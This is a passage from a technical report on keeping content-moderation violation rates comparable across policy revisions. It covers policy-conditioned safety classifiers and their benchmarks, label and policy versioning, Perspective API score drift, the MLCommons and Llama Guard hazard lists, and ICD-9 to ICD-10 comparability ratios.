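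CoPE's developers trained it on the same content paired with contradictory policies. In such a dataset, the comment about the church and its schools would appear once with version 1 and the label "violating", and once with version 2 and the label "not violating". A model that ignores the policy always gets one of the two wrong, so it can reduce its errors only by using the policy text.

The training data covers seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and incivility. For each area, the team wrote a moderately strict policy and four differently worded variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, it then made three to five small variants of each policy by deleting a subcategory, such as one protected group, and leaving the rest unchanged. This gave each of those areas 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for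 the same content. The different wording makes the model less likely to identify a policy by its phrasing, and the small deletions train it to detect when a few words change the correct label.

To produce so many labels, the team used a method it calls binocular labelling:

1. Write a policy and have a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. Have an automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 label the same items under both wordings.
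3. Review by hand only the items that received different labels, and keep the label that follows the original policy more faithfully.
4. Clarify the policy where the mismatches exposed an ambiguity, and repeat until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

People never see an item that the tool mislabels under both wordings. The 0.9 threshold also allows a larger difference in violation rates than it seems to. If one wording flags 300 of 10,000 items and the other flags 245 of the same 300, the F1 score is 0.9, but the violation rates are 3.0% and 2.45%. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning could therefore shift the violation rate by as much as the change in behaviour did under the old rule in the chatbot example.

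The finished model has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single 0 or 1. The developers tested it on content and policies held back from training, and on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset. The table compares it with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The last two columns show how many items each model flags for every 100 real violations, calculated from the published precision and recall.

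| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 | CoPE, flags per 100 violations | GPT-4o, flags per 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 104 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% | 110 | 86 |
| Incivility | 90% | 75% | 94 | 139 |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 86 | 76 |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 112 | 111 |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 113 | 17 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o on every test. But a company that used CoPE to measure violation rates would overstate self-harm by 12% and understate sexual content by 14%, even if violations were as common on its platform as in the test data. Violations are usually much rarer on real platforms, so false positives would make up a larger share of the content CoPE flags.

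The evaluation uses only English content and policies, and its tables leave out violent threats and drug sales. The developers don't know whether the low harassment score comes from inconsistent data or from the difficulty of the subject. The tables also score each verdict separately, so they don't show how often CoPE changes its verdict on the same item when the policy changes.

### A test with matched policies

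Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built an image benchmark around that question in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Its 2,000 test cases use only 265 images, each paired with seven or eight different sets of policies on average. All but three of the images are acceptable in some cases and violating in others. For example, a medical policy permits an educational picture containing nudity, but a family-safety policy blocks it.

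Three vision models listed facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and the majority answer was used for each fact. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts. This keeps mistakes about the image separate from the policy decision, so the correct label for an image changes only when the rules do. People who judged the cases without seeing these labels agreed with 89% of them.

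Song and colleagues report a paired score alongside F1. Each pair has the same image and type of risk, but one policy blocks the image and the other permits it. The model gets credit only if it labels both cases correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that always gave an image the same label under both policies would score zero. A model that flagged everything would therefore score zero, but its F1 score would be 67% if half the cases were violations.

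| Model | F1, average | F1, held-out policies | Paired score, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 54.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 27.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

The specialized safety classifiers Llama Guard and GuardReasoner do far worse than random guessing on the pairs. They mostly recognize risky images and give the same verdict regardless of the policy. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google do better, but each still fails about half the pairs.

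Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard themselves. Its 76.9% is the average of two F1 scores, 86.8% on policies from the family used in training and 67.0% on policies it had never seen. On the unseen policies, Gemini 3 Flash has the higher F1 score, although PolicyShiftGuard scores higher on pairs there too, at 70.4% to 55.9%. A company that edits its policy is giving the model one it has not seen, so 67.0% is the better guide to what the company should expect.

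The training had two stages. In the first, Song and colleagues shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model could not rely on either. In the second, they trained on matched pairs with a penalty of

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m-[\,s(x,v_{\text{block}})-s(x,v_{\text{permit}})\,]\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the model's score for "violating" on image $x$. The penalty disappears only when the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the permitting policy by a margin $m$. Without this term, the second stage made the model worse, lowering its average F1 from 72.9% to 59.2%. More examples of changed policies were evidently not enough, and the model had to learn from the contrast between them.

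In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to records of what AI agents do, such as sending a file or changing a database. They trained a model on pairs in which the record stays the same and a permission or exception in the policy changes. They also reordered and renamed the rules without changing the correct answer. Their largest model was right on 89.5% of their own test and on 76.8% of DynaBench, which tests whether conversations follow rules supplied by the user. DynaGuard-8B, from the developers of DynaBench, scored 80.1% on DynaBench but only 64.1% on the AdaGuard test. Each model does better on the test its own developers built, so these scores don't predict how well either model will follow another company's policy.

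AdaGuard also lists every rule the agent broke. A complete list would avoid much relabelling, since an analyst could delete a rule or merge two and recount the violations from the stored lists. A new exemption would still require running AdaGuard again. The lists are not yet reliable enough for this, because AdaGuard identified exactly the right set of rules in only 77.1% of cases on its own test.

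### Several policies at once

A platform has many policies, and supplying them together takes less computation than running the model once for each. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested supplying several policies at once to two freely downloadable models that reason about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold set for every policy supplied.

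| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (used inside OpenAI) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% |

These figures understate the accuracy on each policy, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. Either figure is still low for measuring a policy edit that affects one answer in a hundred.

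OpenAI also tested the models on the moderation dataset that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. OpenAI's policies had changed since then, so it adapted one to fit the old labels, and both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 score of 82.9%. This is a small example of the promised comparability, because OpenAI only had to change the policy text, whereas an ordinary classifier would have required replacing the old labels.

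OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. It therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner assesses. This saves money but can undermine comparability. If a small classifier was trained on the old policy, it may miss newly banned content, and the Safety Reasoner will never receive that content, however well it follows the new text. To measure the rate of violations, a company would need to send the reasoning model a random sample that bypasses the filter.

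### Deleting a rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether classifiers change their verdicts when rules are removed from the policy they are given. For each item that violated the policy, it deleted only the rules the item broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply user-defined policies, did so in only 36%.

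A classifier that takes the policy as an input can make a trend appear reversed. In the chatbot example, the old policy forbids answers of types A and B, and the new one drops the rule against B. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes under the old policy but still flags some B answers under the new one.

| B verdicts that change when the rule goes | Period 1, new policy | Period 2, new policy | Measured change |
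|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (correct) | 1.00% | 1.50% | +0.50 points |
| 82% | 1.36% | 1.68% | +0.32 points |
| 64% | 1.72% | 1.86% | +0.14 points |
| 36% | 2.28% | 2.14% | −0.14 points |

Type B became rarer, so the leftover flags fall from one period to the next and hide the rise in type A. Below 50%, the company would report an improvement when behaviour, judged by the new policy, had got worse. Correcting for the grader's errors would need a separate false alarm rate for each period, because the answers that cause false alarms became less common.

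Training on more policies helps less than one might hope. For *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small safety model on cases that were each presented in several formats, such as a question, a conversation and an agent's log. In another experiment, they added policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent's actions comply with a supplied policy.

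| Test | F1 without added policies | F1 with added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8% | 70.3% |
| DynaBench | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| ATBench | 66.4% | 66.5% |

The score rose by 5.5 points on the test that covers the same subjects as the added policies. It hardly changed on DynaBench, which also supplies a policy with each item but uses different rules, or on ATBench, a test of agent safety. The experiment used one small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the added data had no matched pairs like those of Song and colleagues, so the experiment doesn't rule out better results from another kind of training.

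Training a model under one policy can destroy its ability to follow others. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models under one of five policies and tested them under all five. The most permissive policy counts no image as unsafe, and a model trained on it with ordinary labelled examples learned to label every image safe, scoring 100% under that policy and zero under the other four. Reinforcement learning caused less damage. But a model that Piao and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning to adapt to different policies had a paired score of 4.0% when Song and colleagues tested it.

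### Wording, order and settings

A verdict can also change when the policy stays the same in substance. When Li and colleagues gave models the same rules in a different order, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, and only about 87% of its verdicts stayed consistent across the orderings. A company that reorganized its policy document for easier reading could therefore change its measured violation rate.

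At Spotify, Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same policies in several styles, including shorter, longer and bulleted versions, and tested it on 2,115 descriptions from playlist requests. Accuracy was highest with bullet points and lowest with the longest text. A version with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different verdicts on some items. Two versions that are each wrong on about 21% of items could disagree on up to 42% of them, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that their labels are interchangeable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that rewording the content instead of the policy can also change the verdicts.

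Palla and colleagues point out that labelled datasets used to provide some protection against such accidents, because thousands of other labels diluted the mistakes of a few annotators who misunderstood a rule. A badly phrased sentence in a prompt, however, affects every item. When a verdict looks wrong, it is also hard to tell whether the cause is the policy text, the model's interpretation of it, or both together. In comparisons over time, a policy effect measured with one wording may therefore partly be an effect of that wording.

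A company can check for this with a placebo edit, which means rewording the old policy several times without changing its meaning, as CoPE's developers did, and labeling the same sample under each wording. If those rewordings move the violation rate by up to 0.4 points, a real edit that appears to move it by 0.3 points has no demonstrated effect. Experts should also check some of the verdicts that stayed the same under the new policy, since a classifier that keeps applying a deleted rule will give the same verdicts under both policies.

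The model's settings also affect its labels. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a model from the bank Capital One that is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' model of the same name. They also ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, on a test with policies that the Capital One model had not seen in training. Its F1 score was 86.7% at the lowest level and 77.7% at the highest, where each item took about 63 seconds instead of eight. At one item at a time, the 40,000 verdicts in the chatbot example would take nearly four days at the lowest level and 29 days at the highest. A company that raised the effort to get better labels would have paid more for worse ones, and could not have compared them directly with its earlier labels.

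Capital One's model reasons only about the policies it predicts will be difficult for a given item. This takes about a third less time than reasoning about all of them, with the same F1 score of 88.2% on the unseen policies. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model, scored 88.8% without task-specific training, so companies may increasingly use ordinary models as policy-conditioned graders. Every change that developers make to those models will then also change the graders.

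Replacing the model changes the labeller, even if the policy text is identical. *CoPE* cites research in which classifiers of similar accuracy gave different labels because of details as minor as the random seed used in training. A company can keep the exact file of a downloadable model, such as CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard, and run it again years later. If the model is hosted by another company, it has to rely on the host to keep the old version available.

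### Choosing the definition

Even if a classifier followed every policy perfectly, researchers would still have to choose which policy to use for a comparison. Under the five policies of Piao and colleagues, the share of unsafe images in the same collection ranges from 0% to 59%.

When posts are easy to relabel, it is also easier to choose a definition for the result it gives. *CoPE* presents the chance to try different formulations before committing to one as a benefit for safety teams, and it does help them find ambiguities. But a company that runs ten drafts over last year's posts also learns which draft gives the lowest violation rate. If the company fixes the comparison policy before it relabels the posts, readers have less reason to suspect that it picked the draft for its result.

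The classifier may in turn influence what the policy says. CoPE's training method works only with policies on which human labellers agree at an F1 score of at least 0.9, and its developers avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. The judgement on the Facebook post that quoted Goebbels depended on intention, because users defended the post as criticism of false information. Palla and colleagues worry that platforms will come to prefer simple rules that models can apply consistently, even where those rules serve the policy's purpose less well. If a platform dropped the author's intention from its rules for this reason, its labels would be more consistent but would no longer measure the same thing as its old ones.

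## Recording which policy version a label was made under

A policy-conditioned classifier can apply an old policy only if someone has kept the text. Similarly, a company can compare its stored labels only if it knows which policy version each one was made under. Recording the version takes almost no effort at the time of labelling, but working it out years later can be impossible.

### What to store with each label

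A label record should let someone repeat the labelling, or see exactly how two labels differ. In this invented example, a grader has labelled the comment about the church and its schools twice.

| Field | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Comment 4817, posted 2 March 2025 | Comment 4817, posted 2 March 2025 |
| Verdict | Violating | Not violating |
| Category | Hate speech | None |
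| Policy version | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Guideline version | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Labeller | Grader G, release 5 | Grader G, release 5 |
| Prompt | Template 12 | Template 12 |
| Labelled on | 9 June 2025 | 9 June 2025 |

Only the policy and guideline differ, so the edit explains the new verdict, as long as the grader gives the same answer when it repeats a task. If a human reviewer had made the first label, the record would show that the labeller had changed too. The guideline needs its own version number because companies can rewrite it without changing the public policy.

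Clinical trials already use records like this. Flywheel's *Versioning*, the documentation for a commercial data-collection tool, describes how the software gives each published protocol a permanent number and links every task to one of those numbers. Staff can then recreate the form and checks used for any old result.

### Why old labels should stay

When reviewers relabel an item, they should record the new label beside the old one, as in Pinterest's two columns. Overwriting the old label destroys the evidence of which items the policy change permitted and which it banned.

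A company that overwrites its labels also can't reproduce the rates it has already published. If it later reverses the policy change, it has to pay for the old labels again. If the relabelling stops halfway, the archive mixes labels made under two policies but looks like a single set.

A second label for every item in an archive of 200,000 would take up 40 megabytes at 200 bytes per label, so storage is not a serious obstacle. A stronger objection to keeping the old labels is that engineers might train a classifier on them by mistake. The company can prevent most such mistakes by showing only labels from the current policy version by default.

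### The Perspective API

The Perspective API is an example of a labeller with no version number. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update or letting users choose an older version.

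*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt for a language model and a continuation. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to the API again.

| | Published by September 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
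|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (score above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring at least 0.75 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and one about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. But many of the prompts rescored as non-toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex". Without notes on each update, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from Jigsaw fixing errors and how much from it changing its standard.

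The updates also affected HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of its 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic. Rescoring usually lowered the older toxicity scores, so the published ranking had tended to favour models added later.

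Rescoring only part of the data causes another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many sorted the prompts by their published scores while scoring the answers with the current API. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than rescoring both did, probably because the "toxic" group still contained thousands of harmless prompts like the one about the football club. Researchers therefore also need to record the version of the labels they used to select a sample.

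Two studies can get different scores for the same text from the Perspective API. RealToxicityPrompts uses the score for the whole text, while HELM uses the score for the first section that the API picks out. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the API scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its documentation. A label record should therefore include the score, the threshold and the part of the item that the labeller saw.

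Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the date of every score. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and rescore every model if the control scores have changed.

These checks will soon be impossible with Perspective itself. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't directly help users switch. Hartmann and colleagues, who found 241 papers that used or studied the API, have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026. The API doesn't identify its version, so they stored the time of each request, but these times can't show whether Jigsaw retrained the model between two requests.

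After the shutdown, researchers can still compare a new labeller with Perspective on the archived texts, but they won't be able to score new text with Perspective. The version that produced the 2020 scores is already unavailable. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

### Data, labels and policy need separate versions

A dataset should have separate data, label and policy versions, because a single version number may not show which of the three changed. The data version should change when someone adds, removes or edits items, and the label version when someone adds or corrects verdicts. The policy version identifies the rules used to reach each verdict.

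Suppose a company publishes version 1.0 of a dataset and then rewrites its hate-speech policy. The file hasn't changed, so it is still version 1.0, but a user who reads "violating" as "breaks the company's current policy" will now misread some of the labels.

Category codes are easy to misread too. S1 means pornography in the Bluesky dataset from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* but violent crimes in Meta's Llama Guard 4, so combining their labels by code alone would put both kinds of content in the same category.

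Existing documentation standards help only partly. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about how they collected and labelled the data and whether they will update it. Croissant, a format from the AI benchmarking nonprofit MLCommons, makes such information machine-readable. The Croissant file for the Bluesky dataset covers its limitations, sensitive information, intended uses and provenance, according to one of the dataset's two public cards, *ModerationBench*.

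This kind of documentation mainly describes a dataset as a whole, which is enough if every label follows the same policy. If the labels follow two policies, a general note about the change doesn't show which policy each label follows, so the dataset needs a column for the policy version.

### A dataset that spans a policy revision

ModerationBench contains 3,988 Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, and Bluesky revised its community guidelines during that period. The company published a draft on 14 August, in *Updated Terms and Policies* (2025), and the final version on 19 September. The new rules took effect on 15 October, according to Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* (2025).

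Much of the revision reorganized the rules and made their wording more specific, but Bluesky also added a section protecting journalism, education, advocacy and mental health content. That section could change how a moderator judges a post in which someone describes recovering from self-harm. Enforcement changed before the rules did, since Bluesky announced in September that it would restrict accounts more quickly from then on.

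Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) has no version number, only the date of its last update, 19 September. The new policy took effect 26 days later, so anyone who used the update date as its start would assign posts from those 26 days to the wrong version.

ModerationBench doesn't record which policy version each label was made under. The fields on its *ModerationBench* card include Bluesky's own label, the researchers' label and the date of the post, but not the date of labelling. Users can separate posts from before and after the 15 October revision, but they can't tell whether Bluesky labelled an older post before or after it.

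Bluesky's October revision of its community guidelines probably had little effect on the researchers' labels in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, because they labelled every post by the definitions of Bluesky's moderation service, which are separate from the guidelines. However, the guidelines they gave to the AI models have the structure of the revised text, including the new section on protected expression. Some models therefore judged posts from March by guidelines that Bluesky adopted in October.

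The dates matter more when the benchmark is used to assess Bluesky's moderation. One of its four subsets contains posts that resemble moderated ones but that Bluesky hadn't labelled. The researchers judged 34.6% of them unsafe and presented this as a gap in Bluesky's moderation. All of these posts date from March to June, so the result doesn't show how well Bluesky moderated under the new guidelines and stricter enforcement.

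The random subset covers all ten months equally, and about 750 of its 1,000 posts date from before the revision. But the researchers judged only 27 of the 1,000 unsafe, too few to usefully compare the two periods.

The researchers' own labelling guideline also changed. After two annotators had labelled the random posts, they discussed 31 disagreements, resolved 21 and refined the guideline. They then applied the refined version to the other three subsets. A field recording the guideline version for each label would have let users see this change in the data.

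The paper and the card that mentions the Croissant file appear to describe the same labels, but they define some categories differently. The card defines "rude" as harassment, insults or abusive language, while the paper defines it as rude or impolite content without a constructive purpose, which would include swearing at nobody in particular. A user's understanding of "rude" therefore depends on which definition they read.

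### Major and minor versions

Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for AI models, has a version numbering system that could also be used to number policies. Each test has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Its *Task Versioning* says to raise the number when a change could make results incomparable, such as a new prompt, different data or a correction to the scoring. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, for example because a setting was renamed. Each version change also needs an entry in a public log.

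Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates this with made-up scores for MLE-Bench, a test that moved from version 3-A to 4-B when its time limit rose to six minutes.

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o on version 3 with GPT-5 on version 4 gives a gain of 4.6 points, but the gain is only 3.1 or 3.5 points when both models are on the same version. With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, even these gains could be noise. For a fair comparison, developers can rerun the old model on the new version or keep using the old version for new models.

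The software package's version number is a poor substitute for the test's own. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a scoring fix as a "patch", the smallest kind of release, and a new test as a larger, "minor" release, even though only the scoring fix can change old results.

A grader can also change while the test's version number stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service uses a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. A test that calls this service could therefore give different results under the same version number.

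A content policy could use a similar scheme, with a major version number for edits that can change a label and a minor one for all other edits.

| Edit | Version change |
|---|---|
| Widening or narrowing a definition, adding an exemption or moving a threshold | Major |
| Adding, splitting or merging categories | Major |
| Adding an example that settles a disputed case | Major |
| Renaming a category without changing its contents | Minor |
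| Correcting spelling or layout | Minor |

A small edit to a policy can change which content it covers. In October 2025, YouTube replaced a phrase about people "being tortured, dismembered, or decapitated" in its rules on age restrictions for fictional violence. The new text refers more broadly to violence against non-combatants, as Sifaoui (2025) reports in *YouTube updates gambling content rules, clarifies certification standards*. A scene in which soldiers shoot civilians might fit only the new wording.

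When it isn't clear whether an edit is major, the company should treat it as major, because an unnecessary major version only adds a round of checking, while a missed one can create a false trend. The company can also have the same labellers apply the old and new versions of the policy to a few hundred borderline items to see whether the labels differ. If a model does the labelling, the company should run this test even when only the layout changes, because reordering the rules can change the model's labels.

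Open Terms Archive keeps a dated public record of changes to platforms' terms. For example, it shows that LinkedIn removed hate-speech protections for transgender people in July 2025. When a platform doesn't number its policies, outsiders can use these dates to identify which public version a label was made under, but the archive can't show changes to internal guidelines.

### The hazard lists of MLCommons and Llama Guard

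MLCommons maintains a widely used list of AI hazards, and Meta based the categories of its Llama Guard classifiers on it. Both lists have changed several times since 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes an early version of the MLCommons list with 13 categories, only seven of which had tests. According to the full paper, the list's creators expected it to need frequent updates.

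*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the next full version, which has 12 categories. Elections, previously a separate category, now appear under "specialized advice" with finance, health and law.

The table shows how these and other changes affect old labels. The Llama Guard details come from *aiXamine* (2025), *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) and *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), which reprints the Llama Guard 4 list.

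| Revision | Change | Effect on old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 to 3 | Added defamation, elections and code interpreter abuse | "Safe" items may violate a new category |
| Llama Guard 3 to 3 Vision | Left out code interpreter abuse | Labels in that category have no equivalent |
| Llama Guard 3 to 3 Vision | Widened privacy to include identifying people from images | Text labels are unaffected, but "privacy" now covers more |
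| Llama Guard 3 Vision to 4 | Changed a drug-crime example from "using regulated substances" to "trafficking narcotics" | Advice on taking drugs may need relabelling |
| MLCommons 0.5 to 1.0 | Merged elections into specialized advice | Old labels can move to the new category, but new ones can't move back |

The Llama Guard 4 edit is the easiest to miss because the category kept its code, S2, and its name, "Non-Violent Crimes". The examples are not exhaustive, so the edit may not have changed any verdicts, and the only way to find out is to relabel.

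The merger of the elections category is also not clear-cut. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) treats elections as a possible 13th hazard outside the MLCommons list and leaves them out because that part of the standard is still unstable. An analyst would have to compare the definitions before moving any old election labels.

That project also groups the 12 hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. To compare results with MLCommons, it expands each category back into its original hazards. The developers call this "lossy" because a category label doesn't show which hazard applied. Storing the original hazard code beside the new category would avoid the loss.

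MLCommons has since made its verdicts easier to update. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a standard in which labellers give each answer two scores, one for legitimization (making harm seem acceptable) and one for enablement (helping someone cause it). A separate document sets out which scores count as a violation, so MLCommons can change the scoring guide and the violation rule independently.

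Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and an answer violates the standard if either score is at least 2. If MLCommons lowered the threshold to 1, it could recalculate every old verdict from the stored scores. But if it changed what a score of 2 means, labellers would have to score the answers again.

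## Joining a series across a change of definition

With good version records, a company can see exactly where a published series changes definition. It then has to decide whether to break the series there, restate the earlier figures, use both definitions for a time, or link the two parts with a ratio.

| Choice | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Break the series | A note at the date of the change | Readers lose the trend across the edit |
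| Restate the past | Stored items, and a labeller who can apply the new policy to them | Relabelling, and published figures that change |
| Run both definitions | Labels under both versions throughout the overlap | Up to twice the labelling, and two figures that readers can confuse |
| Link with a ratio | One sample labelled under both versions | Wrong figures if the ratio changes over time |

Breaking the series when the definition changes avoids a false claim of comparability, but it is convenient for a company whose figures were getting worse. Frequent edits would also leave each segment too short to show a trend, as would have happened to a quarterly series that restarted with each of Facebook's hate-speech edits in 2020.

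Relabelling old items under the new definition gives readers one consistent series, but a platform can do this only for periods whose items it has kept. AI developers do something similar on a small scale when they retest older models for a new system card. Labelling new items under both definitions doesn't depend on old items, but human reviewers then have to keep two guidelines apart. Using a ratio to convert between the definitions requires the least labelling but relies on the strongest assumption.

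### The comparability ratio

The comparability ratio is the number of violations under the new rule divided by the number under the old rule, among the same items. For period $t$ it is

$$C_t = \frac{R(t,\text{new})}{R(t,\text{old})} = 1 - e_t + n_t$$

where $e_t$ is the share of old violations that the new rule permits, and $n_t$ is the number of newly banned items for each old violation. Analysts multiply an old rate by the ratio to estimate what the new rule would have given.

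In the example with 10,000 chatbot answers per period, where the new policy stops forbidding type B, the ratio of new-policy to old-policy violations is 100/300, or 0.33, in period 1 and 150/250, or 0.6, in period 2. Suppose the company labels only period 1 under both policies, keeps using the old policy in period 2, and switches in period 3. To estimate the period 2 rate under the new policy, it multiplies the old-policy rate of 2.5% by 0.33 and gets 0.83%, but the true rate is 1.5%. If the rate in period 3 is also 1.5%, the linked series shows violations rising by 80%, although the true rate hasn't changed since period 2.

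A margin of error would not have revealed the problem. If the 300 old violations are a random sample, the interval for the ratio is about 0.28 to 0.39, which gives a linked figure for period 2 of between 0.70% and 0.97%. That interval accounts for sampling error in period 1, but not for the later fall in type B's share of violations from two thirds to two fifths.

Linking is safe when the items the edit affects keep a steady share of all violations, and when the ratio comes from the same kind of content and the same labeller as the rates it joins. The company can check the first condition by measuring the ratio more than once. Ratios of 0.58 and 0.60 would introduce an error of about 3%, but if the measurements were 0.33 and 0.60, no single ratio would work.

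Measuring the ratio right before the switch and using it only to join the series at that point also helps. The period 2 ratio joins periods 2 and 3 correctly, but applying it to period 1 converts 3.0% to 1.8%, when the true figure is 1.0%.

### Death certificates coded twice

Health statisticians have the same difficulty whenever the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) changes. The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth starting with deaths in 1999. The tenth had about 8,000 categories instead of about 5,000, and it changed some of the rules for choosing one underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

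*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports how US statisticians measured the effect. They took death certificates from 1996, already coded under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. Software coded most of the records but rejected more than 450,000. Staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand when the first results came out, so the comparison covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total.

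| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders more often choose the disease that led to the pneumonia |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moved both in and out |
| Septicemia (blood infection) | 1.1949 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and septic shock now counts |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | "Alzheimer's-type dementia" now counts |

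Without the ratio, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have seemed to fall by 30% when the tenth revision took effect, mostly because of a broader coding rule, the equivalent of an edit to a labelling guideline. By contrast, the revision renamed suicide "intentional self-harm", and the final ratio for it is 1.0022, close to the 1 that a pure renaming would give.

A ratio near 1 can result from changes that offset each other, as it did for cancer. Many deaths that used to count as pneumonia moved into the cancer category, while others moved out to HIV or to tumours of uncertain behaviour. The total held steady because these flows nearly cancelled, and it would change if one of them grew.

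The page *Comparability ratio*, from the US public health agency CDC, recommends multiplying the 1998 death rate by the comparability ratio to compare it with the 1999 rate. The agency has also recalculated its trends for 1980 to 1998 using old codes that match the new categories more closely. This partial restatement was possible because the detailed codes had survived.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses septicemia as an example. After the adjustment, the state's 1998 deaths come to 379, with a range of 375.3 to 382.7. The state counted 376 deaths in 1999, and the department concluded that there was no substantial change. The unadjusted 1998 figure is about 318, so without the adjustment deaths would have appeared to rise by 18%.

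The conclusion is reasonable, but the range is far too narrow. It reflects only the uncertainty in the national ratio and leaves out chance variation from year to year, which can easily move a count of 379 by 38 in either direction. The calculation also assumes that the national ratio applies to Wisconsin. CDC warns that ratios for the whole population may not apply to particular ages, races or sexes, because their causes of death differ. A platform that measured its ratio on English posts would have the same problem applying it to Arabic posts.

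The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was unstable because doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more certificates each year. The ninth revision counted that term as presenile dementia, and the tenth counted it as Alzheimer's.

| | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ninth revision | 21,397 | 22,725 |
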